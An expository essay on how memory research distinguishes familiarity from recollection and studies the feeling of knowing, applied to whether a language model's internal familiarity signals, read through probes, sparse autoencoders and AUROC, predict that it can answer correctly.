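# Familiarity and Competence in Language Models: Whether Having Seen a Query Before Means Being Able to Answer It

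## Familiarity, recollection and competence

Psychologists who study memory distinguish familiarity from recollection. Familiarity is a signal of having met an item before that brings no detail with it. Recollection is the retrieval of particular details about an item, or about the occasion on which one met it. The usual illustration is a case the psychologist George Mandler described in 1980. A bus passenger sees a man and is certain of having seen him before, but cannot say who he is or where they met. After searching their memory, the passenger may realize that he is the butcher from the supermarket. The initial certainty is familiarity, and retrieving the man's identity is recollection. In a later review, *Familiarity Breeds Attempts*, Mandler contrasted knowing that one has met an object with knowing what it was. Kuruvilla (2026), in *Clinical recognition memory testing in older adults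 should move beyond accuracy alone*, still uses the bus example to explain the distinction to clinicians.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of text to predict how text continues. After training, a model can carry internal signals that respond differently to names, passages and problems it has seen than to ones it has not. Such a signal takes little compute to read and may be present before the model has produced a word of its answer. An overseer, meaning the user or supervising program that decides whether to rely on the answer, might therefore want to use it. But familiarity is a good guide only if it goes with competence, which is the ability to answer correctly, and to keep doing so when the wording changes or when a change in the facts changes the right answer.

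The two can combine in four ways.

| | Able to answer | Unable to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | "Who wrote *Hamlet*?" Title and author stand together in a great many training texts. | The birthplace of a reserve goalkeeper whose name fills hundreds of match reports, none of which gives a birthplace. |
| Unfamiliar | The profit of an invented company whose income and costs the user has just typed in. | The birthday of an invented person. |

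An overseer who trusts familiarity judges correctly in the cases of *Hamlet* and the invented person, but accepts a made-up birthplace for the goalkeeper and rejects a correct subtraction about the company. How often each mistake happens depends on the queries as much as on the model. In a quiz about celebrities, nearly every query may be either familiar and within the model's ability or unfamiliar and beyond it, so familiarity will look like an excellent guide. Familiarity may be close to useless for business problems where the user supplies every name and figure.

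Recollection also differs from competence. A model can retrieve a detail that is false or out of date, and it can get the company's profit right when it has no stored detail to retrieve. Memory experiments mostly test details of the occasion, such as which list a word was on, while a chatbot's overseer usually wants details of the item itself. Someone can forget the geography lesson and still know that Oslo is the capital of Norway. The experiments apply to models by analogy, and the analogy is closer in some respects than in others.

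### How psychologists separate the two

A person who says that a word was on an earlier list may remember reading it or may merely find it familiar, and the answer "yes" doesn't show which. In 1991 the cognitive psychologist Larry Jacoby published a method for separating recollection from familiarity, called process dissociation. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, traces the idea behind it through Jacoby's earlier work. The idea is to compare scores on a test in which familiarity and recollection favour the same response with scores on a test in which they favour opposite responses.

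Jacoby's student Andrew Yonelinas ran a simple version, described in *Consciousness, Control, and Confidence* (Yonelinas, 2001). Students heard two lists of words and then read a third on a screen. In the inclusion test, they were to say yes to a word from any list. In the exclusion test, they were to say yes only to words from the screen. This meant saying no if they recollected hearing a word, but yes if it was familiar and they could not place it. Mistakenly saying yes to a heard word in the exclusion test therefore showed that a student found the word familiar but failed to recollect where it came from.

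Let R be the probability that a student recollects a heard word, and F the probability that the word is familiar enough to earn a yes. Then:

Inclusion = R + (1 − R)F

Exclusion = (1 − R)F

Subtracting the exclusion score from the inclusion score gives R, and dividing the exclusion score by 1 − R gives F. Suppose people accept 80 of 100 heard words under inclusion and 30 of 100 under exclusion. Then R is 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50, and F is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. This means people recollect 50 of the words and find 30 of the other 50 familiar. They accept all 80 under inclusion, but under exclusion they reject the 50 they recollect and wrongly accept the 30 that are only familiar.

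In the real data, words whose pleasantness the students had rated had an inclusion score of 0.77 and an exclusion score of 0.14, so plain subtraction makes R 0.63. Yonelinas reported 0.57 because he corrected for the students' looser standard under inclusion, where they said yes to brand-new words more often (0.19) than under exclusion (0.11). For words whose syllables the students had only counted, the corrected R dropped to 0.25, and familiarity dropped less steeply.

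A more direct method is to ask people. In the remember/know procedure, devised by Endel Tulving, people report after each "yes" whether they recalled some detail of the earlier encounter ("remember") or the word just seemed familiar ("know"). The raw "know" figures are misleading because a word that gets a "remember" cannot also get a "know". In the same study, students gave "know" responses to 27% of the pleasantness words and 32% of the syllable words, which would suggest that shallow study produced more familiarity. Dividing each figure by the share of words not given a "remember" reverses the order, giving about 0.59 (0.27 ÷ 0.46) for the pleasantness words and about 0.40 (0.32 ÷ 0.81) for the syllable words. With that correction, the subjective reports and the process-dissociation scores gave very similar estimates.

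The equations assume that F is the same whether or not recollection succeeds. Critics soon attacked this assumption, in an exchange that Balota recounts. Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman found that estimates of R and F were correlated, which they should not be if the processes are independent. Jacoby and Patrick Shrout replied that the assumption concerns single words on single trials, and that averaging over many words or people can produce such correlations by itself. A later statistical analysis by Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues supported that reply. Curran and Hintzman also found that longer study raised R and, oddly, lowered F. Jacoby reproduced the drop in F when he used their instructions, but not when he used his own.

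The estimates often behave as Jacoby hoped, with recollection (R) changing while familiarity (F) stays nearly constant. Across 20 studies that he and his colleagues reviewed, manipulations such as dividing people's attention changed R by 0.24 on average and F by 0.002. Yonelinas's experiments separated the two less cleanly, since dividing attention cut recollection by 37% and familiarity by about 10%. The method looks dependable for comparing one condition with another, but less dependable for measuring how much familiarity a person has.

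Even so, separating familiarity from recollection has practical uses. Kuruvilla points out that a patient in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease can get a reassuring score on a standard recognition test by relying on familiarity while recollection is already failing. The score does not show how the patient reached the right answers, and test scores for language models have the same defect.

### Two processes or one graded strength

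The psychologist John Wixted and several colleagues reject the view that a person either recollects or falls back on familiarity. Their argument relies largely on a kind of graph called a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. To make one, experimenters ask people to rate, on a six-point scale, how sure they are that a word was on the list. They first count only the surest ratings as a "yes", then relax the cutoff step by step. At each step they plot the share of old words accepted (the hit rate) against the share of new words accepted (the false-alarm rate). In the first experiment of Yonelinas, people who had studied with full attention accepted 49% of old words and 2% of new ones at the strictest cutoff, 76% and 13% in the middle, and 92% and 56% at the loosest.

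If every word had a single memory strength, and old words were stronger on average but had the same spread as new ones, the curve would be symmetrical. Real curves bulge on the left, where people confidently accept many old words and hardly any new ones. Yonelinas attributes the bulge to recollection. In his model, familiarity comes in degrees, but recollection either happens or does not. When it happens, it produces a confident "yes", and it almost never happens for a new word. When he removed the estimated contribution of recollection, the curves were close to symmetrical, as his model requires.

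Wixted explains the same bulge without a threshold. Study strengthens some words more than others, so old words vary more in strength than new ones, and this extra spread produces the bulge. His account still allows for two processes. In *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, Wixted and Stretch (2004) argue that people base each decision on the combined strength of recollection and familiarity. According to Wixted's later review, *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007), studies that directly compare the two models almost unanimously favor signal detection, the graded-strength account. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* argues that recollection itself comes in degrees.

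Curve-fitting alone is unlikely to settle this dispute, because both models have two adjustable quantities and both fit well. They do make different predictions in places, though, so *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* seems premature in concluding that they are just alternative descriptions of the same data. When the curves are replotted in standard-deviation units, Wixted's model predicts a straight line, while Yonelinas's predicts a visible U-shape when people rely heavily on recollection. According to *Recollection and familiarity support auditory working memory*, experiments on visual working memory often produce the U-shape. But working memory lasts only seconds, so this result may not apply to longer-term memory. A defender of graded strength could also accept the U-shape by giving up the bell-shaped distributions and keeping the rest of the theory.

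The other evidence comes from brain damage. Yonelinas (2025), in *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe*, reviews the evidence on his side. Patients who had lost oxygen during cardiac arrest, which tends to injure the hippocampus, were poor at recollection but near normal on familiarity. Rats with hippocampal lesions produced very similar ROCs. A patient known as NB, whose surgeons had removed the left perirhinal cortex (a neighbouring region) but spared the hippocampus, had poor familiarity and intact recollection.

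Wixted and Squire (2010), in *The role of the human hippocampus in familiarity-based and recollection-based recognition memory*, dispute the first of these results. One large study of oxygen-deprived patients found recognition better preserved than free recall only because of one aberrant score among 55 healthy controls. Without that score, the patients were 0.59 standard deviations below the controls on recognition and 0.68 below on recall, and these two deficits did not differ reliably. In a smaller group whose scans confirmed hippocampal damage, the deficits were 1.91 and 1.83. Wixted and Squire also object that many imaging studies compare strong recollected memories with weak familiar ones, so the differences in brain activity may reflect only memory strength.

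A more recent study of nine patients, *Functional Specialization of the Medial Temporal Lobes in Human Recognition Memory*, shows that findings can depend heavily on the analysis. When the researchers measured how much each region had shrunk, hippocampal shrinkage was associated with poor recollection, and shrinkage of the adjoining parahippocampal cortex with poor familiarity. When they instead grouped patients by which region counted as damaged, hippocampal damage was associated with both impairments. NB remains the hardest case to explain by strength alone. Yonelinas cites later patients like NB, but even he no longer assigns each process to one region.

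The outcome matters less for language models than one might expect, because Wixted and Squire grant that a person can be highly confident of having met an item while recollecting nothing about it, which is all the butcher-on-the-bus example requires. Their objections still apply to models with some force. A single confidence score from a model may blend familiarity with retrieved detail, and nobody can then tell from the score which produced it. The strength problem also has a counterpart in models. Famous subjects are more familiar and better documented than obscure ones, so a familiarity signal can appear to predict correct answers merely because fame raises both familiarity and accuracy.

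*Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* criticizes memory researchers for treating a conscious experience as a direct correlate of the underlying process. The corresponding mistake with a language model would be to treat the sentence "I recognize this name" as a measurement of an internal signal. The model generates that sentence like any other output, so whether it matches the signal needs to be checked.

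### Ease mistaken for past exposure

Jacoby and his colleagues argued that much familiarity comes from fluency, the ease with which people process something. People register this ease and attribute it to the past when no other source is apparent. Suppose the passenger on the bus had glimpsed the man in the queue two minutes earlier without noticing. His face would now be slightly easier to process, and the passenger might well attribute that ease to having met him some time ago.

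Jacoby and Kevin Whitehouse tested the idea in 1989 by flashing a word just before each word of a recognition test. As Balota describes it, when the flash matched the test word but was too short to notice (50 or 16 milliseconds), people more often claimed to have studied words that had never been on the list. When the flash lasted half a second and people could see it, they attributed the ease of reading the test word to the flash and rejected more of the new words. Leftover awareness of the short flashes can't explain the false claims, because awareness has the opposite effect.

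Another experiment from the same year showed the error in judgments about the world rather than about memory. Participants read aloud 40 names, such as Sebastian Weisdorf, and the experimenters told them that none of these people were famous. Later, the participants judged which names in a longer list were famous. Those who had read the names with full attention were less likely to call them famous than to call new nonfamous names famous, because they could recollect where they had seen them. The effect reversed for participants who had listened for a target digit while reading. They were more likely to call the old names famous, because the names were still familiar but they could no longer recollect having read them.

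People can also mistake familiarity for truth. Bernstein (2005), in *Making Sense of Memory*, had students read a trivia clue and judge whether a proposed answer was true. A clearly visible word, either the proposed answer or an unrelated word, was flashed for a fifth of a second before or after the clue. When the word came before the clue, students accepted 32% of unstudied false answers that matched it and 26% of those that did not. The match made students more likely to say "true" but did not measurably improve their ability to tell true answers from false ones.

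In a parallel experiment, the students judged whether they had studied the answer word earlier, and a matching flash right before the answer made them more reluctant to say yes. Bernstein's explanation is that remembering requires people to work out where the ease came from, whereas believing does not. Studying the answer words in advance made students somewhat better at separating true from false, but also more inclined to say "true" overall. So exposure can both provide some real information and bias belief. Similar confusions occur when people judge in advance whether they know an answer.

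Someone inspecting a language model can fall into much the same trap. A passage may be easy for the model to predict because it was in the training text, or because it is ordinary, like the opening of a business letter. Jacoby and Mark Dallas concluded in 1981 that relative familiarity matters for people, because one recent encounter makes more difference to a rare word than to a common one. For a model, too, it makes sense to compare how easy a text is to predict with how easy a text of that sort should be.

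### A working test of understanding

An experimenter can check whether a word was on a list by looking at the list. It is harder to tell whether a person or a program understands an answer, and philosophers have long disagreed about what would settle the question. A simpler test is enough for deciding whether to rely on an answer. The answer should stay the same when the question is reworded and change when the relevant facts change.

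If Ann buys three boxes of twelve eggs and drops five, she has 31 whole eggs left. A model's answer should still be 31 if someone rewords the problem as three dozen eggs of which five broke on the way home, and it should change to 43 if Ann buys four boxes. Both checks are necessary. A program that always printed 31 would pass the first, and a program that gave a new number whenever anything changed, even Ann's name, would often seem to pass the second. Researchers apply the second check when they alter one condition of a famous puzzle and see whether a model still gives the famous answer.

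The test suits stored facts less well, because nobody can change who wrote *Hamlet*. One can still reword the question ("Who wrote the play about the prince of Denmark?") and change the facts hypothetically ("If scholars proved tomorrow that Christopher Marlowe wrote *Hamlet*, whose name should go on the title page?").

The test does not show how the system reaches its answers. A large enough table of stored answers could pass any fixed set of variations. Using many new variations makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The test also does not measure whether a system can explain its answer, notice that a question lacks a necessary fact, or apply a method to a very different subject, all of which people ordinarily count as part of understanding. It does not measure conscious experience either.

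Testing a model with an altered puzzle can also underestimate its competence. The model may understand the egg problem but make a mistake in the subtraction. It may also take the alteration for a typing error and answer the standard version, as a helpful person might. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks competence. The evidence is stronger if the model reliably answers the standard version but goes wrong whenever the facts change.

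### The machinery for looking inside a model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the passage has a probability of 0.04. This product shrinks quickly as passages get longer, so researchers usually work with the average logarithm of the token probabilities, which is a model's closest equivalent to fluency.

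A language model processes its input through a stack of layers. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, and each layer does arithmetic on these lists and passes on the updated versions. The numbers at a given layer are called activations, and they change with every input. The weights, which determine the arithmetic, stay fixed once training has ended. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and it changes the weights again. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes declines to.

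A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from a model's activations. In the simplest case, it multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To build a familiarity probe, a researcher collects activations for names the model has seen and names it has not, trains the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. If the labels instead record whether the model's answer was right, the same procedure produces a probe that predicts correctness. The labels determine what the probe measures, and it is easy to build one kind and describe it as the other. Even a successful probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe detects.

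With a probe, the researcher has to know beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder does not require that. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once, and then to rebuild the original activations from those few. In a common form, training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, the fᵢ are the strengths of the features, and λ sets the price of using them. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name. The name is a hypothesis. A feature that is active on famous people might be responding to fame, or to a capitalized pair of words in the middle of a sentence.

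Researchers test whether a feature affects a model's behavior by intervening on it. A feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and steering means adding a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model runs, or removing their component along it. If adding a "known name" direction makes the model answer questions about invented people, and removing it makes the model decline questions about real ones, then the direction has some causal effect on whether the model answers. A large enough change in any direction will disrupt a model, so researchers also need to test changes of the same size in random directions.

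The AUROC is a way to grade a signal. It is the area under the kind of curve the memory researchers plot, and it equals the chance that the signal ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Here are six invented questions with a familiarity score for each.

| Familiarity score | Had the model met the subject? | Was the answer right? |
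|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | yes |
| 0.90 | yes | no |
| 0.80 | yes | no |
| 0.70 | yes | yes |
| 0.30 | no | yes |
| 0.10 | no | no |

The score perfectly separates subjects the model has seen from those it hasn't. Pairing each of the four seen subjects with each of the two unseen ones gives eight pairs, and the seen subject scores higher in all eight, so the AUROC is 1. The same score predicts right answers poorly. Pairing each of the three right answers with each of the three wrong ones gives nine pairs. The right answer at 0.95 scores higher than all three wrong ones, but those at 0.70 and 0.30 score higher than only the wrong one at 0.10. The right answer therefore scores higher in five of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.56.

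An overseer who accepted every answer scoring above 0.5 would accept two right answers and two wrong ones, and would reject a right answer that scored 0.30. The AUROC does not give those counts, because they depend on where the overseer sets the cutoff and how many of the questions the model can answer.

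## How people judge that they know before they answer

Someone who cannot think of an actor's name must decide whether to keep trying, look it up or give up. The feeling of knowing guides this decision. It is a judgment, made before the answer comes to mind, that one knows the answer or would recognize it. When the feeling is strongest, the name seems to be on the tip of one's tongue. Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied how accurate the feeling is and what produces it, and researchers now ask language models to make the same kind of prediction.

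### Hart's procedure and how to score it

In 1965 the psychologist J. T. Hart introduced the recall-judgment-recognition procedure, which became the standard test. Participants first try to recall the answer to a general-knowledge question, such as the name of the largest planet in the solar system (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984). Those who fail then judge whether they would recognize the answer if they saw it. Finally, they choose from a list, in this case Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Recognition is usually more sensitive than recall, so this last step can detect differences among answers that participants failed to recall.

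Hart found that people could predict better than chance which of these answers they would recognize. Many later studies found the same, though the predictions were far from perfect. Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that directly detects whether the answer is in memory, even when they cannot retrieve it. Psychologists call this the trace-access view, a trace being the record that an experience leaves in memory. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares the monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which shows whether a file exists without anyone having to open it. Such a monitor would save people from long searches for things they never learned. It would also account for the accuracy of the feeling, so only the errors would need explaining.

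Researchers usually score accuracy by computing the Goodman-Kruskal gamma correlation for each participant. Here are five invented questions that someone failed to answer, with that person's rating of the chance of recognizing each answer.

| Rating (0 to 100) | Recognized the answer later? |
|---|---|
| 90 | yes |
| 70 | yes |
| 70 | no |
| 50 | yes |
| 30 | no |

Pairing each of the three recognized answers with each of the two missed ones gives six pairs. The recognized answer has the higher rating in four pairs (C = 4) and the lower rating in one, 50 against 70 (D = 1). The remaining pair, 70 against 70, is a tie, so it doesn't count toward gamma.

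Gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6

A gamma of 1 means that the ratings put every untied pair in the right order, 0 means they do no better than chance, and −1 means they put every untied pair in the wrong order. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so an AUROC of 0.75 corresponds to a gamma of 0.5.

Gamma depends only on the order of the ratings. If the person in the example had added ten points to every rating, gamma would still be 0.6. A person can therefore have a high gamma and still be grossly overconfident, so it helps to look at the average ratings as well.

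### Judging by the question

Lynne Reder, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in 1987 that people judge whether they know an answer by how familiar the question seems. This is the cue-familiarity account, in which a cue is whatever prompts a memory search, such as the words of a question. In her experiments, people first judged how common various words were, and some of those words later appeared in general-knowledge questions. People were then more inclined to think they could answer those questions, but they were no better at recalling or recognizing the answers.

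Arithmetic allows tighter control, because hardly anyone starts an experiment knowing 23 × 27 by heart. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people many such problems and repeated some of them, so that people gradually learned some of the answers. Before answering, people had to say quickly whether they would retrieve the answer from memory or calculate it. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, describe the timing. People had 850 milliseconds to choose, which was meant to be too short to retrieve the answer first. They then had 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct retrievals earned much more than correct calculations, so people had a reason to retrieve when they thought they could.

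Reder and Ritter separately varied how often people saw whole arithmetic problems and how often they saw the parts. Exposure to the parts predicted people's choice to retrieve an answer from memory better than knowledge of the answer did, although the feeling of knowing had at first seemed to rise with that knowledge. People who had practised 25 + 39 were more likely to think they knew 25 × 39, which they had never seen. They chose to retrieve as often for problems with a switched operator as for the originals.

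Another possible explanation is that someone who sees 25 × 39 may misread it as the old addition problem, so that 64 begins to come to mind. The person would then be responding to an early glimpse of an answer, though the wrong one. Schunn and colleagues tested this by including some problems that people rarely got to answer. On five of every seven presentations of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as people had chosen between retrieving and calculating. Those presentations made the problems more familiar without linking them to an answer, so they should not have affected people's choices if people were relying on glimpses of answers.

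The more often people had judged a problem, the more often they chose to retrieve the answer from memory, even after the researchers controlled for how often people had tried to answer it. For the same total time spent on a problem, people chose to retrieve about as often for rarely answered problems as for the others. Yet they knew the answers to only about 10% of the rarely answered problems, compared with 26% of the others.

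Overall, the same people were very good at choosing. Their gamma was 0.82 for multiplication and 0.87 for an invented operation the experimenters had taught them. Three quarters of the trials used ordinary problems, and each time people saw one, they also worked out the answer and were shown the correct one. So familiarity was a good sign of knowledge in most of the experiment, but it misled people on the problems where the experimenters had separated the two.

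Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, separated familiarity from recall. People studied pairs of words and later tried to recall the second word (the target) when they saw the first (the cue). Rating half of the cues for pleasantness beforehand made those cues more familiar. This raised people's feeling of knowing for targets they could not recall, but it did not improve recall. Generating the targets, instead of just reading them, improved recall but did not change the feeling of knowing.

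The results of a third experiment were less clear. It used general-knowledge questions and exposed people to the cues or targets after they had tried to recall the answers. Both kinds of exposure raised the feeling of knowing. When the researchers fixed what they considered problems with the design, only exposure to the cues raised it. Metcalfe and colleagues (1993) had people learn two lists of word pairs. Repeating the cue words from the first list in the second raised the feeling of knowing, but repeating the target words did not.

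Conversely, an unfamiliar question can lead people to conclude quickly that they do not know the answer. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) reviews studies in which researchers made questions that people could not answer more familiar. People then took longer to say "don't know", and more of them wrongly said they knew the answer.

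The priming studies don't settle why a familiar cue raises the feeling of knowing. In an experiment by Metcalfe and colleagues, repeating the cues also led people to produce more answers, both right and wrong, so a familiar cue may raise the feeling by bringing more things to mind.

### Fragments, right and wrong

Asher Koriat, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, built a rival account on that possibility. It began with a study in which Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 definitions and asked for the words. The definitions differed in how well they led people to the right word and, separately, in how strongly they made people feel that they knew it. Repetitive definitions and those that roughly fitted several other words tended to inflate the feeling.

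According to Koriat's accessibility account, people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it and noticing what comes to mind. That might be a first letter, a related name or a memory of where they read it. The more comes to mind, and the more easily, the stronger the feeling of knowing. If nothing does, they expect that nothing will later. They have no separate way to check whether the fragments they retrieve are right.

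To test this, Koriat showed 30 students strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. The students spent the next 18 seconds naming the colors of words on a screen, to stop them rehearsing the letters. They then reported as many letters as they could, rated their chance of recognizing the string, and tried to pick it out from eight strings. The ratings rose steeply with the number of letters reported.

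| Letters reported, right or wrong | Mean rating of the chance of recognition | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 12% |
| 1 | 21% | 53% |
| 2 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 | 64% | 70% |
| 4 | 88% | 90% |

Wrong letters raised the ratings too. Koriat compared trials with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. The average rating was higher with more wrong letters in 19 of 20 comparisons, but recognition was lower in 15 of 19. Twice, a student reported four wrong letters that were the previous trial's string, and the average rating for these two reports was 90.

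Even if wrong fragments help to produce the feeling of knowing, the feeling still predicted recognition because few of the fragments were wrong. Of all the letters that students reported, 88.8% were correct, so the total number of letters was a good guide to whether a student had retained the string. The students' ratings predicted recognition (average gamma 0.55) no better than anyone could have by counting the letters on their answer sheets, right or wrong (0.58).

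The payoff rule probably helped the letter count predict recognition. Students lost all the points for a trial if they reported a single wrong letter, so they had good reason to leave out letters they doubted. A less cautious group would have reported more wrong letters, and the count might have predicted recognition less well.

The account also suggests a flaw in Hart's procedure. Suppose the question is which tiny principality lies between France and Spain. If a participant says "Andorra", the experimenter usually moves on. If the participant says "Liechtenstein", the experimenter asks how likely they are to recognize the right answer, which reveals that Liechtenstein is wrong. The procedure rests on the assumption that people can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is part of what it ought to test. Koriat therefore asked for a rating after every attempt.

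### Deceptive questions

If the feeling of knowing is accurate only because most of what comes to mind is right, it should be inaccurate on questions that bring mostly wrong answers to mind. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions, deliberately including many of this kind. He scored each question on its accessibility, the share of students who gave any answer, and its output-bound accuracy, the share of those answers that were right.

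Output-bound accuracy is different from difficulty. Only six students answered when asked for Bob Dylan's original surname, and all six correctly said Zimmerman, so the question was hard but not deceptive. The question about the first Roman emperor was both hard and deceptive, because fourteen students answered it and none gave the correct answer, Augustus.

For the 52 questions that drew mostly right answers, the feeling of knowing predicted recognition well, with a gamma of 0.69. For the 37 deceptive questions, gamma was −0.05, indistinguishable from zero. When students felt most confident about a deceptive question, they put their chance of picking the right answer from four options at 94% on average, but they picked it 30.5% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%. The contrast held when Koriat looked only at questions a student had left blank, with a gamma of 0.50 for the first group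 and −0.05 for the deceptive one. Blanks didn't affect how the questions were sorted, so in these cases other students' answers predicted how far a student could trust the feeling of knowing.

In a second experiment, 30 new students heard each question and had five seconds to estimate their chance of picking the right answer from two options. Koriat matched the deceptive questions with nondeceptive ones that drew about as many answers, and added a third set that drew hardly any. The results below leave out the few questions that students answered within the five seconds.

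| Type of question | Mean predicted chance | Correct choices | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers mostly right | 76.1% | 73.3% | 0.31 |
| Answers mostly wrong (deceptive) | 76.4% | 43.9% | −0.18 |
| Few answers of any kind | 58.7% | 45.1% | 0.02 |

Students felt equally sure about the first two sets but performed very differently on them. On the last two, they performed nearly the same even though they felt surer about one than the other. Within the deceptive set, students did worse on the questions they felt surer about, and gamma was negative for 24 of the 30.

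The reversal is real but modest, and it depends partly on the test. The wrong alternative for each deceptive question was a strong lure because it was the most common wrong answer in the first experiment. In a third experiment, where students had 30 seconds to search, the deceptive questions showed no reliable relation in either direction. Koriat suggests that people might sometimes avoid being misled because the true things they know also add to the feeling, as when someone who has lived in Canberra is asked about Australia's capital.

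The third experiment also tested whether more fragments come to mind when the feeling is stronger. Students who could not answer wrote down any letters, similar-sounding words or other clues. They produced about 0.38 clues per question for both the deceptive and the nondeceptive sets, but only 0.17 for questions that drew few answers. These numbers are small, perhaps because much of what comes to mind is too vague to write down.

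Conflict between the fragments seems to make little difference. In the second experiment, students felt about as sure about deceptive questions that had drawn four or more different wrong answers (78.4%) as about those that had drawn three or fewer (77.5%). If they had been weighing the evidence carefully, they should have felt less sure when it conflicted.

### Familiarity as the condition for a search

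Reder holds that the feeling of knowing comes before any attempt at retrieval and determines whether people make one, while Koriat holds that it is a by-product of the attempt. Koriat and Levy-Sadot proposed that both accounts are partly right. A familiar subject produces a quick feeling of knowing, which sets off a search, and what the search turns up then strengthens the feeling. If the subject is unfamiliar, people mostly don't search, so it hardly matters how many possible answers they could have thought of. Some researchers suspect that features responding to known names play a similar role in language models.

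The idea came from questions such as "In which US state is Yale University?", which Israeli students were asked. None of them said Connecticut, but 42% gave other answers, naming nine different states between them. Those who gave no answer put their chance of recognizing the right one at 0.45 on average. They recognized it with a probability of 0.08, well below the 0.25 expected from guessing among four alternatives. Another group was asked which state has the College of William and Mary. Nobody offered an answer, and the students rightly felt that they did not know. The same fifty states were possible answers to both questions, but having heard of Yale apparently led students to start considering them.

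Two questions are weak evidence, so Koriat and Levy-Sadot created 18 sets of four questions. Each set covered every combination of a familiar or unfamiliar subject and a category of answers with many or few well-known members.

| | Few candidates come to mind | Many candidates come to mind |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | Who was the choreographer of *Swan Lake*? | Who composed the music for *Swan Lake*? |
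| Unfamiliar subject | Who was the choreographer of *The Legend of Joseph*? | Who composed the music for *The Legend of Joseph*? |

A separate group of students supplied the norms. On a ten-point scale, they rated the familiar subjects 9.0 on average and the unfamiliar ones 2.8. In 40 seconds, they could list about seven members of the large categories and two of the small ones. Questions about familiar and unfamiliar subjects were about equally hard, with correct recall averaging roughly 8% and 7%. Without this match in difficulty, a stronger feeling of knowing for the familiar subjects might have reflected greater knowledge of them.

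In the main experiment, 40 students tried to answer the questions and estimated their chance of picking the right answer from four, on a scale from 25% to 100%. Their estimates averaged 49% for familiar subjects and 33% for unfamiliar ones. But on the recognition test, they were right about 29% of the time for familiar subjects and 27% for unfamiliar ones, both close to the 25% expected from guessing.

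Students also gave higher estimates when the category was large (45% against 38%). A large category offers more ways to be wrong, so it should logically have lowered their estimates. As predicted, category size had a much stronger effect for familiar subjects than for unfamiliar ones. Students also gave more answers for large categories than for small ones when the subject was familiar, but not reliably more when it was unfamiliar.

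In another experiment, students previewed each question and decided whether it should count towards their score. If it counted, a right choice between two alternatives would win a point and a wrong one would lose a point. After ten seconds' thought, they accepted 70% of the questions about familiar subjects and 28% of the others. They were using familiarity to choose questions, but their accuracy did not differ reliably between the questions they accepted and the ones they turned down.

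However, these questions were unusually hard. To match difficulty across each set, the researchers had to choose questions about familiar subjects that almost nobody could answer, and when people know almost nothing, no feeling can predict much. The experiments provide good evidence about what produces the feeling, but little evidence about how well it predicts whether people can answer ordinary questions.

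The evidence that familiarity controls the search is weaker than the evidence that familiarity affects judgments. If category size affected judgments only through a search, it should not matter when people judge at once. It did matter, even when students took only 1.7 seconds to read the question and judge. Koriat and Levy-Sadot suggest that reading a question automatically activates some associations before any deliberate search. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. They also cite a study of tip-of-the-tongue states by Schwartz and Smith, in which extra information had an effect only when the cue was unfamiliar, and they cannot explain why the results differ. It seems safer to say that familiarity encourages a search than that it is necessary for one.

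### The case for direct access

Despite the matching, students in the main 2001 experiment recalled somewhat more answers about familiar subjects than about unfamiliar ones. This could support Hart, since the students may have been detecting traces of the answers when they made their judgments. Koriat and Levy-Sadot therefore reanalyzed the eight sets in which no student had recalled the answer to any of the four questions, and found that familiarity raised the feeling of knowing there too. A trace could still be too weak for recall but strong enough to detect, as Hart originally proposed. But such a trace should also have helped in the recognition test, and across the full set of questions, students recognized answers about familiar subjects no better than those about unfamiliar ones.

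A better argument for direct access is that people can distinguish right answers from wrong ones to some extent. In the first experiment with deceptive questions, students gave average ratings of 95% after a right answer and 84% after a wrong one. Koriat grants that this could support the trace-access view, but he thinks that right answers come to mind more easily and people respond to the ease. In his earlier experiment with letter strings, students retrieved correct letters faster than wrong ones, and faster retrieval went with a stronger feeling of knowing. People could therefore be detecting correctness indirectly, though it is hard to design an experiment that would rule out a small direct contribution as well.

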